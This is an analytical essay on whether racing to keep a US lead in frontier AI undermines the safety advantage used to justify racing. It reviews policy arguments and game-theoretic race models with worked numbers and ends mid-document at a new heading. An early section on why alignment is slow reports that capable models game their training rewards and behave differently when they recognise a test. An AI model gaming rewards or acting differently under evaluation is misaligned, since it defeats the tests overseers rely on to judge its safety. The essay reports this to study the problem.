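# Does racing to keep an AI lead erode the safety advantage that justifies racing?

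## The safety case for staying ahead, and how it could defeat itself

A handful of companies, most of them American, are competing to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and so are the United States and China. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that three to five US companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had joined them.

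Chinese developers have stayed close since then. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so this lag is also a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. The gap varies considerably. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that by early December the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points.

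Many American executives and officials want to keep or widen this lead, partly because they think American developers are more careful about safety than Chinese ones. Their critics answer that developers stop being careful when they race, so the lead loses its safety benefit.

### What safety work is, and why it takes time

A careful developer tests a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Researchers also work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and engineers build safeguards against misuse and theft. Outsiders oversee the company through laws, audits, government testing and independent evaluations.

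Little of this work is quick. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why alignment in particular is slow. Developers train models with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn them. Good behaviour in training does not reveal a model's goal, since many goals would produce the same behaviour. Frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes they then act differently, so passing a test is by itself weak evidence that a model is aligned. Testers have to devise tests that the model does not recognise, and if they find a fault, the developer has to correct it and test again.

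Safety work also competes for researchers and computing power with the work of making the next model more capable. So a developer can cut back on safety work without skipping any tests, by moving people and chips to that other work.

### The safer-hands argument

The safer-hands argument is that a given developer or country should reach powerful AI first because it would handle it more safely than its rivals. In the crude version, the developer or country is just boasting about its own character. The better version is based on the time that a lead provides. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known statement of it in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024).

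Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He therefore expects China to make an all-out effort to build it once its leaders see what is at stake. He thinks a treaty would not hold, because a state that broke it could pull permanently ahead within months. He concludes that somebody will build the technology, and that the most dangerous period will be the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. Getting through it safely might require a six-month delay partway through, or a large share of computing power for alignment. A two-year lead would leave room for this, but a two-month lead would not. Once it had clearly won, the United States would offer China non-interference and a share in the benefits, in return for safety norms and limits on the spread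 of the technology.

This is a serious argument. It does not require American developers to be especially virtuous, only willing to use well the extra time a lead gives them. Its answer to the objection that nobody should build such a thing is that nobody can enforce that choice. Amodei holds a related view. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* (2026) summarises it as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

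Still, the case has several separable premises. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes four:

- AI could in principle give one superpower world dominance.
- It would be good for the United States to have that dominance.
- The United States can actually build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it remains the best American option even after rivals react.

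People who argue for racing usually defend the last of these and say little about the others. Even the last is easy to misread, because a race can leave the United States stronger relative to China but worse off than it would have been without the race.

### The self-undermining argument

The objection accepts the safer-hands premise and follows it through:

1. The rival is less careful, so disaster is more likely if the rival builds powerful AI first.
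2. The more careful side must therefore stay ahead.
3. Staying ahead requires speed, because the rival is moving too.
4. The careful side takes that speed from testing and oversight, which cost time, staff and computing power.
5. Its own risk of causing a disaster rises, and the advantage that justified the race shrinks.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race ahead without restraint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, similarly concedes that a neck-and-neck race would press developers to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its remedy is a longer lead. Both sides agree that close races are dangerous, but they disagree about whether trying to get further ahead will lengthen the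 lead or prompt rivals to speed up and keep it short.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. The first builder would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly near the end of the race, because gradual progress would let other states keep up or intervene. But sudden improvement would also make AI hardest to control, because methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on the next, with little time to find new ones. Racing then draws resources away from control research when it is most needed.

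They also argue that a long American lead might provoke China to attack American data centres, if it believed it was about to lose everything. China would hold off if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close and the "safety-buffer" would be "completely absent", leaving no time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. So a side does better by racing only if it expects the other to race. This result depends on rating mutual restraint above racing alone. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate would rate racing alone above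 10, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The argument also applies only to a race to superintelligence, and they acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological advantage without joining one.

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of a race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. On the third, they argue that building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race favours whoever is least cautious, takes time and money from safety research, and encourages secrecy. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes a US government with a lead would want to use it to improve safety, and they see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration. This seems to me the weakest part of the safer-hands argument, because a lead allows its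 holder to slow down but doesn't ensure that it will.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a military version of the objection, warning that rushing to adopt AI for defence lowers safety thresholds and so harms the national security it was supposed to serve.

### Companies and countries

American AI companies are racing each other as well as China, and the two races need different remedies. An American company that pauses for two months will probably fall behind another American company well before it falls behind a Chinese one. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released flagship models in quick succession while calling for a slowdown in frontier AI, as She Zongming (2026) observed in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column for the Chinese site iFeng. A four-month national lead therefore doesn't guarantee that any single company can pause for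 four months without falling behind. The companies would have to slow down together, either voluntarily or because a government required it.

Rendall and colleagues note that regulation sometimes stops a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between sovereign states, which answer to no common regulator. US and allied export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment may hold back a Chinese developer, but they do nothing to ease the pressure that American companies put on one another.

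Sources also disagree about whether China is racing at all. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) points out that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could bring one about. Anthropic, by contrast, describes well-resourced Chinese laboratories chasing the frontier under a government determined to lead. These accounts are compatible, because Moonshot can be months behind OpenAI, close enough to put pressure on American companies, without any state plan for superintelligence. But the doubts do weaken the claim that China would make an all-out effort whatever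 the United States did.

### Safer than the rival, or safe

The safety differential is easy to confuse with absolute safety. The differential is the difference between the risk of disaster if the leader builds powerful AI first and the risk if the rival does. Absolute safety is how unlikely a disaster is with a given developer, whatever its rivals do. The safer-hands argument requires only a differential, so it can hold even if the absolute risk people face is high.

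An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two can come. Suppose one of two sides will build powerful AI first. If the leader does not race, it comes first with probability 0.6. The risk of disaster is 10% if the leader builds the system and 30% if the rival does. The total risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

Now suppose that racing raises the leader's chance of coming first to 0.9. If the leader stays as careful as before, the total risk falls to 12%, and the safer-hands argument succeeds. But if racing raises the leader's own risk to *r*, the total becomes 0.9*r* + 3%, which exceeds 18% once *r* passes about 16.7%. Racing then makes disaster more likely, even if the leader is still much safer than the rival and very likely to win.

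The rival may cut corners in response too. If that raises its risk to 40%, the total risk is 0.9*r* + 4%, and the threshold falls to about 15.6%.

| Case | Leader's chance of coming first | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Safety differential | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 18% |
| Racing, no loss of care | 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 12% |
| Racing, some loss of care | 0.9 | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 16.5% |
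| Racing, greater loss of care | 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 21% |
| Racing, both sides less careful | 0.9 | 18% | 40% | 22 points | 20.2% |

In the third row, racing is still worth it even though it has eroded the leader's safety advantage. In the last row, that advantage has grown because the rival's standards fell further than the leader's, but the total risk is higher than it would be without a race. A shrinking safety advantage is therefore a warning sign, but it is not enough to tell whether racing was a mistake.

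The stronger the existing lead, the less a race can add to it, and the less care the leader can give up before racing increases total risk. For example, a leader with a 0.85 probability of coming first without racing faces a total risk of 13%. If racing raises that probability only to 0.9, the leader's own risk can rise to about 11.1% before the total exceeds 13%.

The calculation leaves out timing, though racing probably brings powerful AI sooner and so leaves everyone less time to prepare. It also counts only disasters, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory in itself, as a route to permanent dictatorship. Anyone who shares that fear can add it to the rival's figure, and will then accept more danger from their own side. If the rival's victory counts as a 50% risk instead of 30%, and racing does not change that, the leader's own risk can rise to 23.3% before racing stops being worthwhile.

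Some writers reject the comparison. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, arguing that current techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. If that is right, both risk figures are close to 100%, so the differential is close to zero and it hardly matters who comes first.

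Nobody knows the true numbers. But past conduct, experiments and models can help with four questions on which the result depends:

1. Do developers and governments buy speed with safety?
2. Does the rival's practice change too?
3. Does anyone who holds a lead ever spend it on safety?
4. Can a country or company keep a lead by means other than speed?

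## A formal model in which a larger lead allows more safety

Game theory gives one way to work out how much safety a developer would give up to win, and how much a lead would change that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a model simple enough to solve by hand. Several later models of AI races build on it.

### How the model works

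Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources and ranges from 0 to some maximum μ. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The outcome for every team then depends on the winner's safety. With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that ruins all the teams. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish building their AIs.

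A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The winner's expected payoff equals its own safety level, and each loser's expected payoff is 1 − *e* times the winner's safety level.

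Because enmity is a ratio, someone can fear a rival greatly and still have low enmity. A government that dreads Chinese dominance but thinks human extinction ten times worse has an enmity of only 0.1.

### Why a lead buys safety

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety *s*₁, the runner-up's safety *s*₂, and the lead *D*, measured as the difference in capability rather than in months.

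1. If the runner-up loses, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*₁. If it cuts its own safety far enough to win, it expects *s*₂.
2. So it will keep cutting as long as *s*₂ is above (1 − *e*)*s*₁, and it will stop at *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁, where winning is worth no more to it than losing.
3. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. It slows down until the scores are level, which happens when *s*₁ − *s*₂ = *D*. (The leader wins ties.)
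4. Putting the two equations together gives *s*₁ − (1 − *e*)*s*₁ = *D*, and so *s*₁ = *D*/*e*.

Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions, and a larger lead does not increase safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives this model's safety levels for both teams as a limiting case of a more general model.

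| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Runner-up's safety | Safety differential | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2, doubling enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. The safety differential stays at 0.2, because it equals the lead at any level of enmity until the leader reaches full safety. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, but someone who checked only whether the leader was still safer than its rival would see no change. Returning the leader's safety to 0.5 would require doubling the lead to 0.4.

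This supports the better version of the safer-hands argument. The two teams have the same values and the same fear of disaster, and the leader is safer only because it is ahead. But the model's assumptions remove the argument's weakest point. Winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader has no other use for its lead and uses all of it for safety. A real company might prefer to use the time to take customers from its rivals.

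The model also partly supports the self-undermining argument, because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, and a race can raise both. Suppose an all-out effort lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.6. The leader's safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, while its safety advantage over the runner-up grows from 0.2 to 0.25. In this case, racing widens the safety advantage but makes everyone less safe.

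### Whose fear matters

All the teams in the model have the same level of enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. The leader is going to win, and its safety is limited by how far the runner-up would go to stop it. If the United States is ahead, Chinese fear of an American victory makes American developers cut corners, while American fear of a Chinese victory has no effect. This holds only while the leader is sure of its lead. If luck or ignorance makes the result uncertain, the leader's own enmity also gives it a reason to cut safety.

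Treating the safer-hands belief as high enmity is an interpretation, and it fits only part of the argument. Enmity measures how bad it would be if a rival's AI *worked*. Aschenbrenner's fear that a Chinese victory would lead to permanent dictatorship is enmity in this sense. Enmity doesn't cover the belief that the rival is careless and so more likely to cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't represent that belief, because its teams differ only in capability.

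In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), going first is worth more to a player who thinks itself safer than its rival. The added value is the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the player's own chance of building the AI safely and the rival's. If a government puts those chances at 90% and 70%, and the harm at 10, going first is worth an extra 2. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm from a disaster, so the players most worried about disaster have the strongest motive to race. The premium also depends on what players believe, so two rivals who each think themselves safer will both act on it, though at most one can be right. It also assumes that the rival will go ahead if the player holds back.

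A leader can also lower enmity directly. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the original model, under which every developer promises to give away part of the prize if it wins, so losing hurts less. Suppose enmity is 0.8, the winner must give away half the prize, and the teams regard those donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity falls to about 0.44, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.45.

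Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits with China would come only after an American victory, but in the model a promise can make the race safer only if the runner-up believes it during the race. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to break its word.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that chance fixes each team's capability, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Averaging over all the possible draws gives the overall risk of disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, and μ is at least as large as *e*, the risk with *n* teams is

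1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

For two teams with μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 0.8, this comes to 1 − 0.417 + 0.003, or 58.7%. Lowering *e* to 0.4 reduces it to 34.7%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these risks when enmity is 0.8:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
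|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 75.0% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

In the model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they then have less reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety, and one that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

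Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on enmity and on μ. When μ is high, capability matters more than corner-cutting, and danger arises more often if capabilities are public, because it arises whenever the top two teams happen to be close. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

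Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief about a rival's lead can thus start a rush, though building missiles quickly isn't quite the same as building them carelessly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds secrecy harmful in a model where firms can respond to each other over time.

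Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. In the μ = 1 case above, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 58.7% to 79.2%. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk.

Later papers reach conflicting conclusions about this result. In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that adding a second competitor creates the danger, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed and raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge. If their result holds, having several American developers at the frontier is more dangerous than having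 one, however far ahead of China they all are.

### What changes under other assumptions

The formula *s*₁ = *D*/*e* depends on several assumptions that don't hold for real developers.

**The model gives developers no way to buy a lead.** Chance sets each developer's capability, so a developer can go faster only by cutting safety. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value of a lead, but it doesn't cover ways of getting one, such as investment or export controls. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) fills part of this gap with a model in which a government can make computing power cheaper for one developer. With a large enough subsidy, that developer can both win and be very safe. This supports widening a lead by means other than haste, as long as doing so doesn't alarm the rival so much that enmity rises faster than the lead.

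**The model assumes that the highest score always wins.** Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let luck affect the result, and luck matters less as the "decisiveness" of the race, *m*, increases. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 50% chance of winning if *m* is 0, about 73% if *m* is 5 and about 98% if *m* is 20. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety then does more to improve a team's odds. They suggest that research is least decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and becomes more decisive as the goal gets nearer. If they are right, the pressure to cut safety would be greatest near the end of a race, when Aschenbrenner would want to use the lead for safety work.

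Luck also changes the model's result about information. Unless the race is highly decisive, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because teams can then see when the gap between them is too large for racing to be worthwhile.

**The model assumes that all teams mind a disaster equally.** The safer-hands argument says they don't, and the model is easy to adjust for this. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.3. Suppose the runner-up minds a disaster less, and values it at 0.25 instead of 0. It will then accept more risk to win, and cuts its safety to 0.175. The leader minds a disaster as much as before, but has to cut its own safety to 0.375 to stay ahead.

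Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same effect when they assumed that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster. A democracy racing an autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. Polborn found a more extreme result, in which the most reckless player alone determines how much danger everyone accepts. These results support the self-undermining argument, because the more reckless the rival is, the more safety the leader must give up to beat it. They don't show that the leader should let the rival win, since the rival would be even more dangerous.

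**The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster.** In practice, a company that comes second can still release a dangerous AI system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the risk of disaster, every team took fewer precautions, because each got less of the benefit of its own care.

**Teams choose a precise level of safety.** *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two states a simpler choice, to pause or to race, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race, as one would expect from the original model. When both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.

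There are two further situations that Armstrong and colleagues did not find. In one, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. In the other, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. So even a leader that uses its lead for safety may not end the race.

**In this model, the race happens all at once.** *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, with players copying whichever strategy is doing better. Players who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race for a large prize, if the unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off playing safe when the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe play spreads only when that risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play spreads even though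 it leaves everyone worse off, and regulation would help.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and safe players usually do better. So expecting powerful AI soon could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest, and unsafe play became much less common. The AI industry has a few dominant companies, so it may resemble these networks more than a group of equally connected players.

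*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology as they race, and finds an exception to the rule that a larger lead is safer. If enmity is high and the laggard can still win, it will gamble on a technology that it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then take more risks to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. The danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. It also falls if the laggard drops so far behind that it gives up. A moderate lead can therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a very large lead. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

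**The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit.** Some precautions slow development less than that, and a test that finds a fault early may even save time. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 could maintain a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. It would gain as much safety as it would from doubling its lead, without having to move further ahead of its rivals. But Stafford and colleagues warn that safety improvements can raise the overall risk, because a state that holds back its most powerful technology as too dangerous may start to use it once it is somewhat safer.

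## Models in which safety research needs time

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a developer chooses a level of safety and has it immediately. But safety research takes time, so a race can make AI more dangerous even if no company skips a test, because companies replace each generation of models before researchers have learned much from it.

### Less time at every level

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) bases its version of this argument on a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The model has a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI a developer has built so far, and a safety range, which is the most capable AI it could handle safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier. Safety research raises the safety range, other AI research raises the frontier, and the developer uses tests and forecasts to track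 how close the two are. If the frontier is about to overtake the safety range, the developer needs "capability restraint", the ability to slow down or stop.

Racing weakens that restraint, and much safety research then loses its value. Developers use tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals to learn whether a model is unsafe, but this knowledge is of little use to a company that cannot stop without falling behind.

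Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models lasts half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it as a research tool. The developer then reaches the next generation with less safety knowledge than it would have had at the slower pace.

This holds only "all else being equal", which is the argument's weakest premise. A race also attracts money, chips and staff. If racing also doubled the resources for safety research, researchers might do the same work in half the time, at least where they could work in parallel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and computing power towards capabilities instead. That is plausible, but they argue from incentives rather than from data on what companies do.

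One reply is that safety research depends on stronger models. Lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research. On this view, slowing AI development slows safety research too.

This reply is partly right and partly wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose safety research yields 1 unit of knowledge a month with level-1 models and 3 units a month with level-2 models. A developer that spends six months at each level reaches level 3 after a year with 6 + 18 = 24 units. A developer going twice as fast reaches it after six months with 3 + 9 = 12 units. At that point the faster developer has twice as much knowledge as the slower one, which has 6 units. But the faster developer is about to build level-3 models with half the knowledge that the slower one will have when it reaches that level.

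If stronger models help safety research, that affects when a developer should slow down more than whether it should. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for slowing down late, when the danger is greatest and the available AI is most useful for alignment work. The argument against slowing down would succeed if safety knowledge came automatically with each gain in capability, however quickly a developer made that gain, because extra months would then add nothing.

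Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that addressing many of the dangers requires laws, treaties and new institutions, and better models don't make legislatures much faster.

Even if they are right that safety research needs time, a government facing a determined rival might still race. In their illustrative payoffs, the added danger lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 for each side, but a side that holds back alone still gets 0. They are unsure whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, and their case rests on the hope of influencing the rival.

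### Three companies and a shared danger

The economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the trade-off in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

Each company divides its computing power, *K*, between serving customers, capability research and safety research. *K* doubles every six months. If a share *x* goes to capability research, capability grows at the rate

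φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The factor φ(*F*) rises tenfold during the takeoff because better models speed up research. Because of the square root, a company needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast.

Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by about 0.086 units a month if 5% of computing power goes to safety research. The hazard, or rate at which disaster threatens at any moment, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × exp(−*S*).

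The first term is the danger of having models this capable in use, and the second is the danger of training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

Delay gives researchers time to learn but also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in *H* from one more month of delay.

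Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Delay then harms the companies only by postponing their rewards, a loss of *r* = 0.25% a month in the model. They should keep slowing down until *V* falls to *r*.

A racing company has two further reasons to hurry. A disaster would also ruin its rivals, but it ignores their losses. And if it finishes earlier, it has a better chance of winning a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. With *N* companies, each stops slowing down where

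*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. Gan sets π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three companies, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule requires.

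| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the harm it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay allowed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
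| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

All these rows assume that 5% of computing power goes to safety. If a regulator raised that to 25% and the three companies kept capability research at 50%, the formulas imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 46%. But more safety work makes speed less dangerous, so the companies race harder. They take computing power from customers and put 75% into capability research, which shortens the takeoff to about 16 months, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4.1%.

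Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. In the model, such an accord can make the race less dangerous but cannot slow it, because each company still gains as much from hurrying.

A company that slows down alone also reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. This case doesn't test the safer-hands argument, because the three companies are equally careful. If the company that slowed down were the most careful one, the benefit would be smaller.

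A company has more reason to slow down first in the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, than in Gan's model. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is large enough. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Gan assumes a prize exactly at the boundary, where they do neither.

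Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of companies above which all of them race, even though each expects building AGI to do the company itself more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a company that stayed out would still suffer from a disaster someone else caused, so it may as well try to win. A company can reason this way without believing it is safer than its rivals. Giving each company more computing power can lower the risk when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because they spend some of it on safety, but raises the risk when there are more.

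### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty. In that example, three companies racing through an 18-month takeoff run a 75% risk of losing control to AI. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk might fall to about 40% with the United States still ahead of China.

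Gan also assumes that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and then sets κ so that 50% is their best choice. So the model shows how strongly the market would have to reward speed for companies to produce such a fast takeoff, and how much they would slow down if the reward were weaker. It doesn't show that competition would produce one.

The 69-month figure depends heavily on the assumption that safety research keeps making progress at a constant rate. By the end of an 18-month race, the companies have about 1.6 units of safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard to 21% of what it would otherwise be. After 69 months they have about 5.9 units, which cuts it to 0.3%. But by the model's formulas, they spend about 57 of those months in the first quarter of the capability scale. If safety research needs stronger models, much of that time would probably achieve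 less. If the companies learned nothing about safety, delay would only add exposure to the hazard, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The row with at most 12 months' delay is more useful for judging what a lead is worth. It doesn't require six years of steady learning, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. A year's delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, which is a large reduction, but few people would accept the remaining risk.

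If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no value of κ makes 50% the companies' best choice. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses already lead them to go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume such a rapid takeoff.

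The calibration also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same total risk into less time makes each month of exposure more dangerous, which strengthens the case for hurrying. If Gan leaves κ unchanged and shortens the full-speed takeoff to nine months, the companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research and finish in seven months. The calibration also fails if more than about 79% of the danger comes from the use of powerful models, or if a year's pause at the start would leave the risk above about 49%.

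### When rivals can hold back without a regulator

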